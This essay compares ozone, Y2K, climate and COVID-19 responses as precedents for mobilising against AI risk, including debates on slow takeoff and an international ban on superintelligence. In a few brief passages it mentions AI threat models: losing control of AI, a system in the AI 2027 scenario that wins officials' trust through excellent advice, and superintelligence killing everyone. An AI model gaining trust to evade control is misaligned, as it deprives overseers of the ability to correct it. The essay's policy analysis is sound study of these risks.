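The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered the threat to the ozone layer by calculation, before anyone had measured any damage. They studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were stable and did not poison people or catch fire. In June 1974 Molina and Rowland pointed out that this stability would let CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer.

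The industry called the theory unproven, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. This was fairly easy because manufacturers could switch to other gases or pumps. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and for several years little more happened.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and satellite images of the "hole" soon appeared around the world. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole had played little part in the talks, but it must have made the subject harder for politicians to ignore. As the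 evidence grew, governments tightened the treaty, and by 1996 rich countries had stopped producing CFCs for nearly all uses.

The American company DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs with about a quarter of world production, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Its substitutes cost more, so it could sell them in large quantities only if its competitors also had to stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

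The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many generations. By the same estimate, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had followed, which is unusual for a treaty.

Ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the discovery. The scientists detected the gas in air samples collected far away, so they did not need permission to inspect any factory.

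The response took more than 21 years from the first warning to the end of CFC production in rich countries. It succeeded because the warning time was even longer. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. Such a program would read 2000 as 1900, and might treat a new bank loan as a century overdue. The American programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971. Few managers acted on it, since they expected to replace their software long before the end of the century, but many kept the old software and built more on top of it.

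By the mid-1990s the Y2K bug was causing some programs to fail when they processed a date after 1999. A Michigan grocer sued its cash register supplier because the registers kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Banks and other large companies began checking their programs line by line. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort. Many companies had kept quiet about the bug for fear of lawsuits, so Congress then gave them some legal protection for sharing what they knew.

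The research company Gartner had forecast that repairing the Year 2000 computer bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put the American total at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days, and a British hospital laboratory gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

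It took about 25 of the 29 years available for people to recognise the danger of the Y2K bug, but the remaining four were enough to deal with it. Programmers already knew how to fix the fault. They could also set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, so sceptical managers did not have to take anyone's word for the danger. Companies did not need a treaty, because each could avoid most of the harm to itself by repairing its own systems. Above all, nobody could postpone the deadline or argue about when it would arrive.

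### Climate change and the war analogy

Climate scientists first tried to repeat the approach that had worked for ozone. *Second Only to Nuclear War*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, describes how they presented climate change at a conference in Toronto in 1988. They borrowed ideas from the debates about the ozone hole and about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun after a nuclear war. The conference called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third.

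Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 rich countries agreed to binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. In 2024, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990.

Giving up fossil fuels puts much more at stake than giving up CFCs did. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and whole regions and countries depend on selling them. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, found that some opponents of climate policy treat the policy itself as the threat to a way of life that relies on fossil fuels, so they can feel that they are defending themselves when they resist it.

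Campaigners frustrated by this slow progress turned to the Second World War. The environmentalist Lester Brown and former Vice President Al Gore were among the early advocates of a wartime effort, according to *Climate Change Is Not World War* (2019), an opinion article that criticises the comparison. The writer and activist Bill McKibben made the best-known version of the case in an August 2016 essay for the *New Republic*. He argued that climate change was literally a world war, with territory being lost and people dying. He quoted an engineer's estimate that, to win, the United States would need about 295 large solar panel factories and a similar effort for wind turbines. American industry's conversion to war production in the 1940s convinced him that this was possible.

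Xconomy's *How a War on Climate Change Could Restore Economic Growth in America* (2016) agrees with McKibben that a wartime-style effort against climate change would bring economic benefits, but finds it unclear who could lead one. The armed forces could give manufacturers orders in the 1940s because they were paying the bills. Someone would have to do the same for climate and keep it up for decades, whereas the United States fought the Second World War for less than four years.

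Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf, then at the University of New South Wales, examined the analogy more cautiously in *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* (2013). They did not expect existing evidence to make governments mobilise, so they wanted plans ready for when a sudden climate disaster shocked them into action, as some people now hope a warning shot will do for AI. They found useful precedents in how wartime governments raised money and directed labour, but those governments had also suspended much of normal democracy. Delina and Diesendorf thought the public was unlikely to unite behind such powers for climate, because the danger was less obvious to non-scientists and rebuilding an energy system was more complicated than fighting a war.

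Economists writing about a wartime-style response to climate change have mostly asked whether people could afford it. J.W. Mason and Andrew Bossie of the Roosevelt Institute found that almost none of the increase in American military output between 1941 and 1944 came from cuts to civilian consumption. The Week's *In a war on climate change, America can have solar panels* concludes that a huge clean energy programme need not make Americans poorer. But Mason and Bossie's finding relies on the same kind of wartime statistics that Higgs considers misleading. The United States also began its mobilisation with millions of unemployed workers, so a country with full employment would have to take more workers from other jobs.

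The economic historian Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, studied how the United States overcame wartime shortages of shipping, aluminium and rubber. He found grounds for optimism because the country did this without a severe fall in living standards. But Americans agreed on the goal to an unusual degree during the war, and he thought the wartime model would be of limited practical use without that political consensus.

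### Do war metaphors do harm?

Critics of the analogy also worry about what would happen if it worked. The energy researchers Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2017 that the language of war brings coercion, secrecy and a search for enemies. Carbon dioxide cannot serve as the enemy for long, because people produce it. A government at war with climate change might turn on oil companies, foreign countries or its own motorists, and anyone who questioned its methods could look disloyal.

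Political scientists call the wider pattern securitisation, in which leaders persuade people that an issue threatens their survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics. Martin, in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists the usual objections, which include stronger executive power, suspended rights and a weaker rule of law. Boulton (2022), however, used military methods of threat analysis in *PLAN E* to design a climate response meant to avoid draconian rule from above.

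The analogy also means different things in different countries. Americans may remember the war as a time when their factories saved the world, but the Breakthrough Institute's *Bold and Fair Climate Mobilization Looks Different from WWII* points out that it reminds many Chinese people of eight years of suffering under Japanese invasion. This is a serious weakness in a slogan for global climate action, because China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country and makes most of the world's solar panels. The analogy would have the same weakness for AI, since any agreement to restrain AI would need China's support.

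Climate policy so far shows little sign of the coercion that critics of the wartime analogy feared, but the analogy has not been properly tested. The European Union and Britain have set rules that push car makers towards electric cars over years rather than weeks. To protect the climate, no government has rationed petrol or halted car production, as the United States did for the war in 1942. Wartime coercion followed from emergency powers, which climate campaigners have not obtained.

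### What the climate campaign achieved

The campaign changed what politicians said. In 2016 the Democratic Party's platform promised to fight climate change with a mobilisation on a scale not seen since the Second World War. That December Darebin, a suburban council in Melbourne, became the first government to declare a climate emergency, and more than 2,000 others, most of them local, have since done the same. In February 2019 two Democratic members of Congress proposed a Green New Deal, which called for "a new national, social, industrial and economic mobilization". No senator voted for it when it came to a vote the next month. Most Democrats voted "present" in protest at what they saw as a Republican stunt.

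The results were much more modest. The Climate Mobilization, an American group founded in 2014, wanted the United States to reach net zero emissions by 2025. The country came nowhere near that. Its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, offered an estimated $370 billion, mainly in tax credits and other voluntary incentives for companies and households. In 2025 a new Congress ended many of those credits early. Wartime governments can also reverse their policies, but voters are less likely to remove them over the war effort while the country is under attack.

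Factories did eventually expand production of clean energy equipment quickly, for other reasons. German subsidies created a market for solar panels, Chinese manufacturers built enormous plants to supply it, and panels became roughly 90% cheaper over the 2010s. The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar power in 2010 and about 600 in 2024. Annual installations therefore grew 29% a year, doubling every two and three quarter years. American military aircraft production doubled every eight months early in the Second World War, but nobody sustained that pace for 14 years.

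This growth has slowed the rise in emissions without yet reversing it. The US government could halt car production in nine weeks in 1942 because Americans could manage for a few years with the cars they had. People can't go without energy in the same way, so countries have to build most of a new energy system before they can shut down the one that runs on coal, oil and gas. This makes climate change an especially hard case for mobilisation.

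### Nathan Sears on great powers

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. He called this macrosecuritisation failure, in which someone with the standing to speak on an issue warns that it threatens all humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, examines three cases in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

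Sears also compared a wider set of dangers. Belfield's (2023) tribute to him, *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats on which the great powers came to agree. Sears treated the ozone hole as at least a partial success too. Belfield lists atomic control, climate change, the abolition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI as failures.

In Sears's account, two stories compete whenever a danger without an enemy appears. In one, humanity is at risk and countries must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is at risk and must become stronger than its rivals. Which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on who has influence at home and what they want, and on what leaders believe about the threat. Attempts at joint restraint fail when leaders fear one another more than the common danger.

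Rivalry alone does not prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the ozone treaty during the Cold War, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other. Neither country could use CFCs to defeat the other. Agreement seems to depend on whether giving something up would leave a country weaker than its rival, and the Baruch Plan fits this explanation very well.

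Sears's coding is open to question. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as one of the few successes, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to the country's nuclear arsenal. It is also hard to say how much the theory of nuclear winter contributed to later cuts in nuclear weapons, because those cuts had several other causes.

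The verdict on AI deserves particular caution because Sears finished his dissertation before most governments had paid much attention to the danger of losing control of AI. He could show that states had treated AI largely as a source of national power, but not how they would eventually respond to that danger. It would be circular to count AI among the past failures and then use those failures to predict what would happen with AI.

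Other scholars dispute the explanation or the remedy. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) compared atomic control in the 1940s with the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They connect both failures to ideas about time, because anyone who warns of an existential threat asks people to accept that humanity's future may be finite. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry that protecting humanity could become an excuse for surveillance and policing. Kester and Sovacool had a similar worry about a war on climate change.

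*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and emphasises timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* explains that when atomic weapons were new, Truman was only half persuaded that they threatened humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time more people accepted the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. The risk of nuclear war in any one year also seemed low, so each government had a reason to leave the problem to the next. The article suggests that AI might follow the same course if each step towards more powerful systems brings large profits and only a small immediate risk.

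### What the successes had in common

| Danger | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Firm deadline | Visible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ozone loss | Yes, for most uses | Yes | Set by treaty | From 1985 |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes, repair | No | Yes | In tests |
| Climate change | Only recently | No | No | Slowly growing |

Visible evidence was clearly not enough by itself, since the ruins of Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement on the atomic bomb. Having few producers helped with CFCs, because a small number of companies could settle the matter, but there was no agreement on the bomb even when only one country had it. The response to the year 2000 fault succeeded although it involved thousands of organisations, each of which had reason to act on its own.

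In these four cases, the best single guide to how people responded is how much those who had to act would lose by acting. Companies could fix their software and carry on as before, and DuPont could sell a different gas. But Stalin believed that accepting inspectors would expose his country to attack, and a coal region could not give up coal without a new source of income. Cheap substitutes matter largely because they reduce these losses. Four cases are too few, though, to separate the effects of the different features with much confidence.

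AI has some of the features that helped. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they rely on an even smaller number of chip makers. People could also keep using existing AI systems while the training of larger ones was halted, much as Americans kept driving their old cars in 1942. But the leading companies and governments expect enormous gains from going further, and each fears what a rival would do with the same technology. In that respect AI is much more like the atomic bomb than like CFCs. It also has no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000, so people can always argue that there is still time to go a little further.

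### When prevention succeeds

Soon after 1 January 2000, many people decided that the year 2000 computer fault had been a hoax or that repairing it had wasted money. They could point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had spent much less than the United States and had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs others had already made. They could also point to the many faults programmers had found in testing. Both sides were probably partly right, since the repairs prevented failures but some organisations checked far more than they needed to.

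The better a precaution works, the less necessary it looks afterwards, which is sometimes called the prevention paradox. Public health officials faced this problem again during COVID-19. It has been less of a problem for the ozone treaty, because scientists had measured the damage before governments acted and could then watch it begin to heal. Nobody could observe a similar recovery after the year 2000 computer repairs.

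The paradox also distorts the historical record that forecasters use. People can easily mistake a prevented disaster for a false alarm, so a list of past warnings may understate how often societies respond in time. The opposite mistake is also possible, because anyone who paid for an unnecessary precaution can claim that it worked. Schubert cites the year 2000 bug as a case where people avoided a disaster that forecasters had expected. That is fair only to the extent that the disaster would otherwise have happened. The same doubt would arise if an AI company introduced strict safeguards and then had no serious accident.

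## What did COVID-19 show about emergency response?

Governments had only weeks to decide how to respond to COVID-19, compared with the decades they had to argue about ozone loss and climate change. Nearly all of them faced the same virus within three months, so their delays in responding are easier to compare than those of the countries that fought Germany.

### From the first reports to lockdown

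On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, warned local hospitals about cases of pneumonia with no known cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the cases through three separate channels the next day, according to *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request. WHO alerted every government on 5 January, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January.

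Chinese officials recognised the danger before they acknowledged it publicly. According to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus. On 14 January, national health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. The same day, WHO repeated a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", although WHO (2020) says it also told reporters that limited transmission was possible. Chinese experts confirmed on television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan locked down three days later.

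WHO's emergency committee was evenly split on 23 January 2020 over whether to recommend its highest level of alarm. WHO raised that alarm on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments then did little until March, and the Independent Panel calls February "a lost month". By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

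| Place | Lockdown of the whole city or country | Days after 31 December 2019 | Reported deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 23 January | 23 | 25 |
| Italy | 9 March | 69 | more than 400 |
| Britain | 23 March | 83 | more than 300 |
| New Zealand | 25 March | 85 | 0 |
| Taiwan | none in 2020 | – | – |

Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day its disease control agency wrote to WHO to ask about the outbreak. Taiwan recorded seven deaths in 2020. New Zealand locked down two days later than Britain but much earlier in its own outbreak, with only about 200 known cases, so counting days from the first reports makes its response look slower than it was.

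Britain's 83 days are hard to divide between recognising the danger and deciding how to respond. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that by 13 March it was clear there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. If recognition came then, it took 73 days and the decision took 10. If WHO's alarm is counted as the point of recognition, recognition took 30 days and the decision took 53. The Inquiry's explanation points mostly to slow recognition. Britain was testing too few people to see how far the virus had spread, and ministers had heard that the country was well prepared.

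The Independent Panel found a similar problem elsewhere, along with a belief that it would cost less to wait and see. When it compared 28 countries, those that tried hardest to contain the virus were mostly in Asia and the Pacific. Several had suffered in 2003 from SARS, a related but less contagious disease, and had since set up new health agencies and clear chains of command. SARS served as a warning shot mainly for the countries it hit. Geography also helped, since an island's borders are easier to close, though Thailand and Vietnam, which have land borders, also did well.

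Delay was costly because infections multiplied. Phillips, Zhang and Petherick (2021), in *A year of living distantly*, report that new cases worldwide rose from 5,700 a week to 479,000 in the five weeks to 1 April, growing 2.4-fold each week. At that rate cases double every five and a half days, although wider testing accounts for some of the increase. In a simple model, infections grow 2.4-fold each week until a lockdown and then fall at a steady rate. Locking down a week earlier would then reduce deaths by:

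1 − 1/2.4 = 58%

More detailed modelling for the UK Inquiry produced a similar result. Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, said that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025). Any such figure depends on what people would have done without an order. The Inquiry also thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown if the government had introduced milder measures before 16 March.

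### Half the world at home

After the lost month, governments moved very quickly. Phillips and colleagues used an Oxford University tracker that scores the strictness of each country's restrictions from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March 2020, 90% of countries scored 25 or less. By the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95, and most countries had not yet recorded a death from the virus. Governments were reacting to events abroad and to other governments' actions.

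AFP's *Coronavirus* (2020) tracks the number of people whose governments had told or urged them to stay at home. The count rose from 500 million on 18 March to three billion a week later, after India locked down, and to 4.5 billion, or 58% of the world's population, on 17 April. Eastern Eye's *Half of humanity in virus confinement* reports an earlier AFP count of 3.9 billion people, of whom only about 2.8 billion faced compulsory confinement.

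In 2020 much of the world shut down far more than a single industry in about three weeks, while the US government took nine weeks after Pearl Harbor to stop its car industry. A lockdown needed little besides an order, police and people willing to obey. It also protected the country that imposed it, whatever its neighbours did. A country that halted AI training alone would get less protection, because a dangerous system built elsewhere could still reach it.

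The fear that people would soon tire of restrictions, which some policymakers gave as a reason for delay, was exaggerated. British planners had also exaggerated the panic that bombing would cause, but the fear of fatigue had more basis. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of almost 239,000 people in 14 countries, and data on policy and people's movements in 124 countries. Between March and December 2020, people kept their distance from one another less and less, but the decline slowed over time. Mask wearing, which is much less of a burden, rose steadily. The surveys relied on people's own accounts, which may overstate how well they complied. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* found that compliance among about 20,000 people in the Netherlands stayed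 mostly stable from December 2020 to March 2022, while support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic.

Governments also became less responsive. The Philippines issued its first stay-at-home order when it was recording 19 cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern in most countries that locked down more than once. In Australia the number fell instead, from about 330 cases a day at the first order to 60, 19 and then 5 at later ones. Australia had nearly eliminated the virus and wanted to keep it out, whereas governments that had come to tolerate thousands of cases acted only after a larger outbreak each time.

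### Operation Warp Speed

The fastest large project of the pandemic was Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme that President Trump announced on 15 May 2020. A vaccine maker normally tests a product for safety in a few people, then for effectiveness in thousands, and only then pays for large-scale production. This avoids wasting money on vaccines that fail, but it often takes ten years. Warp Speed ran these stages in parallel, and the government bore most of the financial risk.

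| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists make the genome public |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | Trump announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their final large trials |
| 11 December | The United States authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 18 December | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine |

Officials backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not end the programme. They placed orders before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, provided that regulators authorised them. Other contracts also paid for development, and for factories to start production during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have had to throw the doses away. The companies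 still ran full trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the time they saved came mainly from removing the gaps between stages.

Backing several candidates greatly improves the odds. If each has a probability p of succeeding within a year, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of n candidates succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each vaccine candidate had a 30% chance of success, a single candidate would probably fail, but six independent candidates would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The true odds would have been somewhat worse, because the six real candidates all targeted the same protein on the virus and so were not independent. The United States authorised two of the six in 2020 and a third in February 2021.

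The first American authorisation came just under seven months after Trump's announcement and 11 months after the genome was published. In April, public health experts had called a timeline of 12 to 18 months optimistic. Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer paid for its own trials, its German partner BioNTech had help from the German government, and Britain approved their vaccine nine days before the United States did. Research on HIV, Ebola and cancer had also supplied much of the technology. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit founded in 2017 for this kind of emergency, was funding vaccine work by 20 January. American aircraft factories had similarly depended on designs begun before June 1940.

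Production was slower than research. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released just over 60 million by the end of that month. Almost 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time the first vaccine was authorised.

### Masks, tests and ventilators

Simpler products, such as face masks and protective suits, were harder to get. In early February 2020, WHO warned of delays of four to six months for them, and by March the world's factories could meet only about 60% of the need. Countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the swine flu outbreak of 2009. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. Production was concentrated in a few countries, so most governments could not simply order more from domestic factories. The same problem has slowed production of artillery shells since 2022.

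The test kits that the US disease control agency sent out in early February gave unreliable results, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. South Korean officials met company scientists in January to ask for tests and approved the first on 4 February. The American delay in testing also made officials slower to recognise how far the virus had spread, because they could not count infections without testing for them.

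Ventilators seemed the best opportunity to convert factories to emergency production. General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small ventilator company, on 20 March. Their first machines reached hospitals four weeks later, and they had built 30,000 for the government by the start of September. Ford and GE Healthcare finished another 50,000 at about the same time. Both car makers worked from existing designs, so they avoided most of the trouble that Ford had with bombers at Willow Run.

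But deaths in the first American wave peaked in mid-April, when General Motors was delivering its first machines. Doctors had also started to use ventilators more sparingly, and many of the new ones went into storage. The General Motors contract called for about 6,000 ventilators by 1 June, 73 days after the partnership began. At the same pace, an order placed when WHO raised its alarm on 30 January would have produced them by 12 April. The companies converted quickly, but they started seven weeks after the alarm, so most of their ventilators came too late for the first wave.

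### Was the pandemic like a war?

The economist and investor William Janeway argued in Project Syndicate in 2020 that the pandemic had little in common with America's mobilisation in the Second World War except the forced shutdown of civilian business. In the 1940s the army, the navy and America's allies wanted different goods from the same factories. The pandemic required only a few products, in an obvious order: protective equipment and ventilators, then tests, then a vaccine. On the other hand, wartime firms had more orders than they could fill, while many firms in 2020 had no customers and needed public money to survive.

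Janeway therefore thought that managing medical supplies should have been much easier than managing a war economy, and he blamed the failure on incompetence at the top. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the president powers that Roosevelt's officials had taken years to work out. Trump used the law to order masks and ventilators, but did not set up a system to distribute them by need. States and federal agencies bid against one another instead, and the price of an N95 mask rose from less than $1 to more than $6. Janeway's criticism of the American response is fair, though better management in Washington could not have ended a worldwide shortage.

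*Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) argues that parts of the wartime model did apply to COVID-19, but that people usually pick the wrong part. Many called for a new Manhattan Project, the effort that built the atomic bomb. That project grew out of the work of a broader agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts and helped develop radar, antibiotics and much else. Its staff asked the armed forces what they needed, paid several teams to work in parallel on the hardest problems, and followed each invention through production to its use at the front.

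Operation Warp Speed used similar methods for vaccines. But nobody did the same for tests, treatments, contact tracing or school safety, and no agency decided which research questions were most urgent. Researchers concentrated on the same topics, and nobody was responsible for sorting through the large number of papers they produced.

Gross and Sampat still see limits to the wartime model. It worked when the problem was urgent and practical, and when one customer, the military, would use the solution. In the pandemic, the customers included hospitals, firms, schools and individuals in a politically divided country. By this test, a government could more easily run such a programme to develop datacenter monitors for its own inspectors than to develop safety methods that every AI company would have to adopt.

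### The argument over slow takeoff

Many AI researchers hope for a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful gradually enough for society to adapt. In one common definition, the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, lists three supposed advantages of a slow takeoff: people can learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. Governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19, and most wasted them. They had seen SARS, they had at least a month to stock up while the virus spread in China, and as late as March many people were still dismissing it as "just like the flu". Krakovna concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

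Rohin Shah, who summarised her post in the *Alignment Newsletter*, disagreed. He noted that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if dangerous AI took years to arrive. He also expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour to show up in weaker systems, so that developers could fix them before building stronger systems. Nobody can test a weaker version of a future virus. He initially argued that the pandemic had also posed many new problems, but conceded that governments had failed at familiar ones too.

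Another critic thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, because in a slow one people would see AI doing important work for years before it became dangerous. Krakovna partly agreed, replying that the scramble of 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation beforehand was a better guide to a slow one. She also said the pandemic had changed her view of the risk from AI only slightly.

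Her distinction weakens Shah's point about the two months. Governments acted in March 2020 because hospitals were filling up in Italy, and a slow takeoff might produce nothing so visible until late. Experts had warned of a pandemic for years, yet most governments had not even kept enough masks. But the record is less bleak than her post suggests, because several of the countries SARS hit hardest learned from it. Krakovna later saw some improvement elsewhere as well, because she thought governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than they had to the original virus, though some banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home.

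### A response with better advice

In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman considers how the pandemic would have gone if everyone had had access to AI advisers with excellent judgement and a track record that anyone could check. He imagines local officials in Wuhan learning from their advisers that hiding an outbreak would end their careers. China might then have stopped travel out of the city in November or December 2019 and contained the virus.

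If COVID-19 had spread anyway, Shulman thinks, the advisers would have told Trump that a faster vaccine was his best route to re-election. They would have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed and running challenge trials, in which researchers infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. He estimates that European governments that haggled over vaccine prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

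Shulman thinks politicians make such mistakes because they fear blame. A minister who buys a vaccine that turns out to be useless looks foolish, while one who buys a good vaccine too late can say that nobody knew it would work. Public advice from a trusted source would make that excuse harder to use.

Britain's experience suggests that trust in the advice would matter more than its quality. The UK Inquiry found that the government's scientific advisers gave it high-quality advice very quickly, yet ministers again acted too late in autumn 2020, despite warnings. AI advisers would also be hard to rely on when the emergency is an AI system out of control. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice.

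### Spending after the emergency

Governments have since spent much less on preventing the next pandemic than experts recommended. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over up to ten years to produce vaccines and tests for new diseases much faster, but Congress never funded anything close to that. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

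Progress on rules has also been slow. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the first cases, but left its terms for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later talks. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO. Krakovna had pointed out that a possible laboratory origin for the virus was a warning about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that nobody seemed to be acting on it. The US government did restrict funding for such research in May 2025. Three months later it cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The first two COVID-19 vaccines it authorised, in 2020, had both used mRNA.

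## Do writers on AI expect people to mobilise against it?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has said that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is "actually pretty high", but that people become more likely to rally against the danger as it grows. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise this hope in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Washington they often meet policymakers who believe that AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem, and neither group will act if each relies on the other.

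Governments mobilised against Covid in March 2020, once hospitals in Italy were filling up, but most had failed to use February to prepare. Writers on AI disagree about whether its dangers would ever become that visible, and about how people would respond if they did.

### If leaders understood the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares base their own hopes on leaders' wish to survive. If superintelligence (AI that outperforms all of humanity combined) would kill everyone, a country gains nothing by building it first. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they address whether some nations would reject a ban. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

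They accept that some leaders might see the odds differently. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might be reckless enough to build it. Rivalry would add to the temptation, since a country that held back would lose the prize and still face the 5% risk from its rival's system. If the chance of death were 95%, the prize would hardly matter. Their argument therefore depends on leaders believing that disaster is very likely. A general sense of serious risk is not enough, since Pichai calls the risk high and his company keeps building AI.

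A few leaders could remain unconvinced. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even they would probably not defy the United States, China, Russia and several other powers if those powers made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw general hope from the Second World War, but they turn to the history of nuclear weapons when they discuss the treaty itself. Many experts expected a large nuclear war after 1945, but none has happened in the more than eighty years since. They also cite the American strike in June 2025 to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons as a precedent for enforcing a ban. But a ban on superintelligence would bind the strongest countries too, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

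Yudkowsky and Soares see lack of understanding as the main obstacle to mobilisation. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from their *If Anyone Builds It*, collects statements by politicians from both American parties, one of whom said that the first country to win the AI race might be the first to lose control. But an adviser they know reported in June 2025 that most members of Congress did not believe AI companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

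### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has described in detail what leaders might agree to once convinced. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow it down until the world is ready.

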